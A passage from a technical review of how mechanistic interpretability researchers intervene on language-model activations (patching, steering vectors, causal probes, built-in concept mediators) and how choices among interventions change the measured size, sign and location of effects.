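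The sign of one effect depended on the method. Head 10 in layer 0 helps the model detect that a name is repeated, so restoring it should make the right answer more likely. Restoring it made the right answer less likely with noise, but not with replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts this head because it receives the noisy vectors directly, and they found that its usual attention pattern largely disappears.

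Later heads also behave abnormally under noise. In normal runs, the name mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacement only switches the roles of the two names, but noise splits the attention between them (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole score difference after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

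Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement where possible, because it produces an ordinary prompt. But an experimenter can still choose which word to replace. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first mention and the other name detected all three with almost every technique. These results are compatible because the first corruption changes which name is repeated and the second changes what the names are, so the two experiments trace different information.

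### Reading a concept and steering with it

Disagreements about size are clearest in activation steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the methods derived a direction for each concept from 144 example texts, half of which expressed it.

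The researchers tested each direction in two ways. First, they used it to detect the concept in new texts and measured the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Second, they added the direction to the model's activations while it answered unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one is low.

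Some of the directions came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
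| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen for detecting the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The first three directions detect concepts about equally well, with no statistically significant difference, but the best of them steers more than five times as well as the worst. Choosing autoencoder features that detect the concept better did not improve steering. A gap like the one between the two truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B is therefore not limited to one concept or one model.

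These scores are not indirect effects. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every direction and chose the best one separately for each concept and method, so two methods may have set the concept to different values. A low score can also result from garbled text, since stronger steering made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction. But because each method used its own best strength, a badly chosen vector length is unlikely to explain the gap between the probe and the difference of means.

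Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, higher than any steering method. This may be because a prompt changes the activations through the network's own computation and so avoids some of the damage that an added vector does, or because it changes much more than one direction in one layer. The comparison does not separate these two explanations.

The ranking also depends on how researchers apply each method. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled autoencoder features with their own supervised procedure. On the same benchmark, these features scored close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and had scored 0.615. Part of the autoencoders' poor result therefore came from the choice of features.

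A direction can detect a concept through anything that tends to accompany it, including activations that have little influence on the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives this explanation and finds that the best direction for steering depends on the concept, the layer, the texts and how the experimenter applies the direction. The directions for detecting and steering were clearly separate for truthfulness and sentiment, but less so for whether the model knows an answer. Researchers would therefore have to measure, for each concept, how much less effective a probe's direction is for steering than the best direction.

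### Whether anything else changed

Two interventions can change a concept equally and still have different effects because one also changes something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both intended and unintended changes in BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target variable was the number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy"), while the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys") was supposed to stay the same.

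They trained separate probes to check the edited activations. Completeness measures how close the checking probe's reading of the target is to the intended one, and selectivity measures how little the reading of the other variable has changed:

completeness = 1 − d(reading after, intended reading)

selectivity = 1 − d(reading after, reading before) / m

Here d is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences), and m is the largest possible distance. For methods that remove a variable, the intended reading gives singular and plural equal probability, and the researchers rescale the distance so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but if the probe was certain of the original value, its completeness and reliability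 are both 0.

They compared six methods. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the activations within a fixed limit, in whatever way best switches the reading of a non-linear probe. AlterRep uses a series of linear probes and moves the activation vector to the opposite side of each. INLP uses the same probes but removes the parts of the vector that they respond to, and RLACE removes a set of directions chosen to make linear probes fail. These are the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

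| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP differ greatly in reliability even though they use the same probes. But they aim for different values, since AlterRep makes a singular subject plural while INLP tries to remove number altogether. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun has grammatical number, so no sentence can show what the activations should look like after removal. The checking probes never saw such a case in training, which may explain some of the low scores.

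The four switching methods aim at the same value, so they are a better test of whether it matters how that value is realized. BERT normally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this to almost zero at most strengths. The other three methods could reduce it as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable settings, where they also changed the other noun more. All four methods therefore support the claim that the subject's number affects the verb. But an indirect effect measured with FGSM could include some of the effect of changing "keys" to "key", and the researcher would wrongly attribute all of it to the subject.

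The three non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It introduced a method that was usually more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD, but FGSM was more selective on one of the grammatical tests. Both studies could detect side effects only on variables for which they trained a probe. In BERT, the only detectable side effect was a change in the grammatical number of one other noun, so a method with perfect selectivity could still have changed the tense or the topic.

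### Activations that the network never produces

An intervention can also push the activations into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues studied how often this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, beginning with a case where it must happen. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius r around (0, 0). One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge. Taking the first activation from the first run and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 × r from the centre. They prove that such mixtures all stay within the normal range only if that range contains every combination of the values that each activation takes. A rectangle with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition, unlike a circle.

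They then tested three common methods on language models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. The first two tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the third used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the edited activation vectors would have to move to match a set of normal ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of normal vectors.

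Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of an activation b, and b tends to be large when another activation a is large. Copying a small positive b into a run with a large a creates a pair that never occurs normally, but b keeps its sign, so the output stays the same. The researcher can still correctly conclude that b affects the output only through its sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim, since the same edit could mislead someone studying a step between b and the output.

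They also constructed a small network in which divergence does mislead. Three units feed into a total, and the network outputs "A" if the total is positive. Either the first or the second unit is active on normal A inputs, and no unit is active on normal B inputs. Adding the difference between the average A and B activations to either of the two possible B inputs changes the output to A. In one case, the first unit produces the change, as it might on a real A input. In the other, the third unit does, although it is never active on normal inputs. An experimenter who checked only the outputs would count both as successes.

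Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited activations produce A when another signal from the context is below 0.75, but they produce a third answer, C, when that signal is higher. Without the edit, a signal of 0.9 would not produce C.

Swapping activations along a single direction can also produce the predicted output through an unexpected route, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in a 2023 paper on "interpretability illusions". Suppose an input a affects the output by a path that bypasses two activations, h1 and h2. The first, h1, copies a, but nothing later uses it. The second, h2, is always 0 in normal runs, but changing it would change the output, which is y = a + 2 × h2. Copying along the direction (1, 1) from a run with a = 2 into a run with a = 0 sets both activations to 1. The output becomes 2, as if a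 had been 2, although neither activation carries any of a's effect in a normal run. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions reported in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The example still shows that a correct output alone can't establish the route. Since h2 never varies in normal runs, any change to it is also a divergence in Grant and colleagues' sense.

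To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. For each swap, they averaged normal activation vectors in which the high-level variables have the intended values, and penalized the distance between this average and the edited vector. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. In a simulated task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced divergence along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

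This is some evidence that natural-looking edits generalize better, although it comes from a simulation. The researchers caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. An average of normal vectors may also be a poor target. In their three-unit network, for example, the average of the two normal A vectors activates none of the units, so the network would not answer A.

### Different vectors with similar results

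If the network ignores many directions, different edits should often produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this makes steering vectors non-identifiable, meaning that the model's behaviour cannot single out one vector as the right one. For small changes, the scores of all possible next tokens respond roughly linearly to a steering vector v:

change in scores ≈ α × J × v,

where α is the steering strength and J is a table of how strongly each score responds to each activation. If J × v0 = 0 for some other vector v0, then J × (v + v0) = J × v, so adding v0 changes nothing. Any multiple of v0 works too, which gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

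The algebra is correct, but it does not show that such a v0 exists. J has far more rows (one for each token in the vocabulary) than columns (one for each activation), so a change in any direction could affect the output. The same v0 would also have to work on every prompt. As evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But with one vector per prompt, 200 prompts cannot reveal variation in more than 199 directions. And a direction in which activations do not vary can still affect the output when someone changes the activations along it, as h2 did in the example above. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same as those that do not affect the output.

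One of the researchers' own tests suggests that adding a random vector to a steering vector often does change the model's output. In their main experiment, the random vectors had a length of only 1 and barely affected classifier scores for traits such as politeness. In a second test, the random vectors were as long as the steering vectors, and the researchers measured how far the next-token scores moved. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the scores by 43.7, and adding the random vector moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. In Llama, the random vectors moved the scores 54% to 84% as far as the steering vectors did.

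The researchers emphasize a different comparison. In Qwen, the gap between the scores under v and under v plus a random vector was 0.67 to 0.73 times the gap between the scores under v and under a random vector alone. But a network that responded equally to all directions would give a ratio of about 0.71 (1 / √2), because v and v plus a random vector differ by one vector length, while v and a random vector are at roughly right angles and differ by √2 lengths. In Llama, the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, mostly because the steering vectors had a stronger effect than random ones.

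These results are compatible with the small differences in classifier scores. A long random vector may change which words the model chooses without making them more polite. The effect on politeness would then be nearly determinate, even though the effect on the exact wording would not be. But when the researchers tried several kinds of prompts, the difference in trait scores reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They attribute these larger differences to noisy classifiers.

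Other studies have found similar behaviour from quite different vectors without deliberately adding random ones. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors derived from different sets of test questions. The vectors were meant to influence how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer. In one model, several of them pointed in similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91). A vector from another set, applied at layer 3, aligned with none of these but still changed the model's behaviour on questions outside its own set. In Qwen-3.5 9B, by contrast, the vectors were moderately similar (0.30 to 0.64), but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

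The vector at layer 3 passes through many more layers than the others, and these may turn it into a change similar to the ones the other vectors produce. Comparing the vectors where the experimenter adds them would not reveal this. But differences in layer cannot explain every case. In image generation, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared two methods' directions for adding a smile or an anime style and found cosine similarities close to zero. It concludes that there are several valid ways to construct an effective steering vector.

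Whether two vectors count as equivalent also depends on the test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings seem identical when looked at, weighed or picked up, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two steering vectors with the same politeness score may differ on a test that measures something else.

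### How much the disagreements matter

The disagreements about effect size are the best supported, and they directly affect mediation analysis. Using the two truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B, one analyst could report that truth accounts for about three quarters of the difference in the model's answers and another could report about an eighth, even though both computed their effects correctly. AxBench makes it likely that such gaps are common, although it did not hold each concept's value fixed.

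The evidence that the sign of an effect depends on how the variable is set is much weaker. Noise reversed the effect of one attention head, but probably by breaking the head. The general truth direction and most of the specific ones also had opposite effects on a model's answers, but the specific ones had only slight effects. None of these studies found a clear counterpart to HDL and LDL, that is, two ordinary realizations of the same value that have large and opposite effects. But researchers have rarely looked for one. Most compare methods meant to produce the same change and report which works best. A much harder test would be to search for natural activations that share a probe reading but push the output in opposite directions.

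Disagreements about location may reflect the experiment more than the network. Noise and replacement gave different locations for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, and the number of layers restored at once also affected the result. In three examples with noise, restoring neighbouring layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects.

In the task with two names, the methods also agreed in that every head Zhang and Nanda detected, with noise or replacement, belongs to the circuit that earlier researchers had found. Noise and replacement disturb the network in different ways, so a head that both detect is unlikely to be an artefact of either. The match with the earlier circuit is less independent, because the researchers who found that circuit had also used patching. It is also little evidence that the methods find every head in the circuit, since both missed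 most of the name movers when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. Two methods that set activations to nearly the same values would agree even if the result depended heavily on how the variable was set. Steering vectors derived from the same examples can agree because they share a confounder, such as topic. Two methods can also agree because neither has any effect, which a comparison with the unsteered model would reveal.

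## Proposals for stating and testing mediation claims

Readers can compare two experiments on "truth" only if each report says which activations the researchers overwrote and what they wrote in. Even then, a report may not explain why the researchers set truth that way. Dobriban notes that a small direct effect can mark a mediator as a promising target for interventions, such as those meant to reduce gender bias. But he judged in 2025 that researchers did not yet have fully rigorous and well-justified methods for intervening on such mediators. Several papers from 2026 bear on this gap. Most concern what researchers should report about an intervention, while one adds layers to a network to give it a clear mediator to intervene on.

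### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers who use causal language should list their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence determines the claimed effect. To show that few do, they audited ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder read the main text of each paper. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state any. Eight relied at least partly on a good test score, such as high interchange intervention accuracy, where they should have stated assumptions. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

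Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. This result adds little to the earlier one, because they saw only the abstract and basic details such as the title, venue and year, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one.

The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it relied on a test score instead. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers relied on a test score. They see the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could produce it too. They chose the ten papers deliberately and acknowledge that the audit can't show how common the problem is.

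Their proposed rule has five parts:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the researchers test it, calculate how the conclusions would change if it failed, or say what finding would count against it.
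5. The paper discusses what would remain of its conclusions if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu apply the rule to the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the name that appears only once. The researchers who found it would have had to state their assumptions, including that the circuit contains every pathway for the task and that patching does not activate parallel ones. Readers would then have known which later results mattered. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that the 118 heads outside the circuit affect the answer counts against the first assumption.

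Someone who reports only the effect of one fully specified patch needs neither assumption, because that effect is exact. The rule matters when a paper also names the mechanism or a concept. However, Lin and Liu do not directly list, for any method, the assumption that other activations with the same high-level value would have the same effect. Researchers could follow the rule without mentioning that they had a choice of activations.

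A disclosure norm may also change less than its supporters hope. Lin and Liu point to economics, where researchers routinely state such assumptions. But in the review that Schuler and colleagues cite, very few mediation analyses included a sensitivity analysis, although the assumptions were well known. Lin and Liu worry that disclosures could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and tests.

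### Naming the explanations that remain

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the quantity they are trying to measure, the class of interventions that would measure it, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. Their running example is refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request. They distinguish three questions about it:

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
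|---|---|---|
| Do the activations in a layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer. | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Does overwriting them change how often the model refuses? | This intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new ways of tricking the model |
| For one prompt that tricked the model, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in this run. | Whether it would work on other prompts |

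Suppose that researchers add α × v to a layer's activations, where v is a steering vector, and the model refuses more often as α grows. The quantity is the change in the refusal rate on a stated set of prompts, and the class of interventions consists of adding multiples of v to that layer within the tested range. The result could arise because the vector represents refusal, mixes several concepts, or works through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the researchers have found a way to control refusal but have not shown that the model contains a variable for it. Testing the vector on other kinds of prompts could rule out some of the alternatives.

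Stating the claim in this form shows that "set refusal to yes" is ambiguous, because it does not define a class of interventions until someone specifies the layer, vector and strength. Joshi and colleagues also warn that a patch's effect may depend on the patch's source, strength and method of insertion. Their checklist for authors includes robustness checks, such as zero, mean and resample ablation.

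These proposals are too strict about questions concerning a single run. With full access, the network's code is a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed, so rerunning the network with a patch and the same sampling noise answers such questions. The objection that ordinary patching lacks a structural model is correct for people without full access. It also applies to "refusal" as a high-level variable, because the code does not define it.

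To estimate how often papers overstate their evidence, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. This figure is uncertain, because estimates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% when seven language models classified the same claims with a fixed prompt. The categories are also inconsistent. The study's codebook lists "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist for authors lists it as a claim about association. The study supports the modest conclusion that causal wording in this field is loose. Joshi and colleagues say it does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

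### Fixing a distribution over interventions

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* replaces a general claim about a mechanism with an average that researchers can estimate. They declare a distribution D over inputs, a distribution Π over interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The target is

θ = average score(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

For activation patching, the score can be the share of the normal behaviour that a patch restores:

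(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. Each term is the output measure in the corresponding run.

The method then gives a confidence interval for θ after every run. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all of these intervals contain θ at once. Researchers can therefore check the results as they come in and stop when they like, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. In the simplest version, the interval after n runs extends on either side of the average by

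√(ln(2 / δn) / (2n)), where δn = 6 × 0.05 / (π² × n²).

After 2,000 runs this is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval that is valid only if the researchers fixed the number of runs in advance. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced the 0.070 to about 0.005 in a test on GPT-2 circuits. Researchers can also look for failures by sampling some interventions more often, as long as they weight the results so that the average still refers to Π.

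The guarantee covers sampling error in this average but not the choice of Π, which can matter far more. One experiment compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. For each test, the researcher replaced some of the units' activations with those from another image and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. The harsher test is not necessarily better, because mixing half of one image's activations with half of another's may produce a state that no image would.

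The same thing happens when Π is a distribution over realizations. In the toy network, with a held at 0, setting z to 2 gives an output of 4 × h1 − 2. The average output is 2 if h1 is uniform between 0 and 2 under Π, and 4 if it is uniform between 1 and 2. With enough runs, a researcher could get a very narrow interval around either number.

Limiting the score to values between 0 and 1 can hide differences too. A patch that restores the normal gap between two names and one that makes the gap twice as large both score 1. This matters for claims about effect size, because the average no longer shows how far some patches overshoot.

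The paper describes its contribution as estimation and explicitly leaves open whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. It also recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, such as weak and strong ones. This provides some of the rigour that Dobriban found lacking, but researchers still have to justify the interventions they average over.

### Reporting a range

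Reporting several distributions is close to Spirtes and Scheines's advice to report the whole range of cholesterol's effects. For mediation, the range would cover the share of an effect that passes through the high-level variable.

In the toy network, changing the input from a = 0, b = 0 to a = 2, b = 0 raises z from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 10. If a stays at 0, setting z to 2 changes the output by 6 when (h1, h2) is (2, 0), by 2 when it is (1, 1), and by −2 when it is (0, 2). The share of the total effect that passes through z is therefore 60%, 20% or −20%. The 60% is exact for the activations that the second input produces, but anyone who reports it as the share for z should also report the other two.

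More runs make a confidence interval narrower, but trying more realizations can only widen the range over realizations or leave it unchanged. Someone who tried only (2, 0) and (1, 1) would report 20% to 60% and miss the negative effect. How convincing a narrow range is therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers searched. They also have to say which realizations they allowed.

A practical way to do this is to patch many natural realizations into the same set of base prompts and report the spread of effects as well as the average. The effect of a patch also depends on the run that receives it, so giving each source its own base prompt would mix variation between base prompts into the spread. *The Hydra Effect* already used several source prompts for each original prompt, so studies with this design could report a range with little extra work.

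For the toy network, a full statement would be: "With a held at 0, copying h1 and h2 from inputs with z = 2 changed the output by between −2 and 6." If the statement also gave the average, it would have to include how often each source input occurred. For LLaMA-2-13B, the two truth directions give a range of 0.13 to 0.77. Either number alone would look more informative, but the range lets readers see that they shouldn't rely on just one. A wide range also gives researchers a reason to look for a narrower variable with more consistent effects.

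### Building the mediator into the network

Another option is to add a mediator to the network instead of looking for one. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with CCW-Net, which keeps most of a trained network unchanged and feeds its last hidden layer into a new layer with a separate vector for each named concept. A new output layer receives only these vectors, so the input can affect the output only through the concept layer, and its direct effect is zero by design. For one task, flying an aircraft behind another, the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive".

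The new layers learn to perform the task and recognize the concepts. Extra training penalties apply when absent concepts affect the output or when the effects of the present ones don't add up to the right action. To measure these effects, Rountree and colleagues compared similar test inputs that differed in their concepts, swapped concept vectors between them, and recorded how much each vector changed the output. In the aircraft task, the concepts labelled as present carried 94.5% of the effect. They carried 88.1% without the extra penalties and 50.0% in an earlier design that recognized the concepts almost as accurately.

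Accurate recognition is poor evidence of mediation. In a test where 10% of the labels were wrong, the share carried by the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while recognition accuracy hardly changed.

The share for each concept is much less certain than the total. When the labels were "lead pursuit" and "climb", the "climb" vector carried an average of 32% of the effect over ten training runs (95% confidence interval about 16% to 48%). So even with a built-in mediator, the share that passes through one named concept can depend heavily on the random start of training.

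The design also leaves some choice of realization. In the aircraft task, each concept is a vector of 16 numbers whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how it appears in that situation. Setting "climb" to present therefore fixes the length, at least roughly, but not the direction. During training, Rountree and colleagues draw the vector from a learned distribution that depends on the input and the labels, which is another distribution over realizations. They also test versions with one number per concept, which leave almost no choice except the sign.

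One of the penalties makes the concepts less useful as controls, because it penalizes any change in the output when an absent concept is switched on. This stops irrelevant concepts from influencing the action, but it also discourages the output from changing when someone switches on "climb" by hand, presumably to make the aircraft climb.

CCW-Net is the most direct of these answers to Dobriban for people who can replace part of a network, because it provides a mediator with a known place in the computation and a defined "absent" setting. It is much less informative about the original network, whose output layer takes its input directly from the last hidden layer and may use information that the concept vectors omit. Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the new layers. Producing similar actions would not show that the original network used the same concepts, since networks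 can compute the same function in different ways, as small networks can with XOR. In a car-racing task, the actions were not very close. CCW-Net's squared error was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier design, although both completed the course.

To learn about the original network, researchers would have to change its last hidden layer until CCW-Net's concept layer registered "climb" and then check whether the original output layer also made the aircraft climb. But many settings of that hidden layer could register as "climb", so the researchers would again have to choose one.
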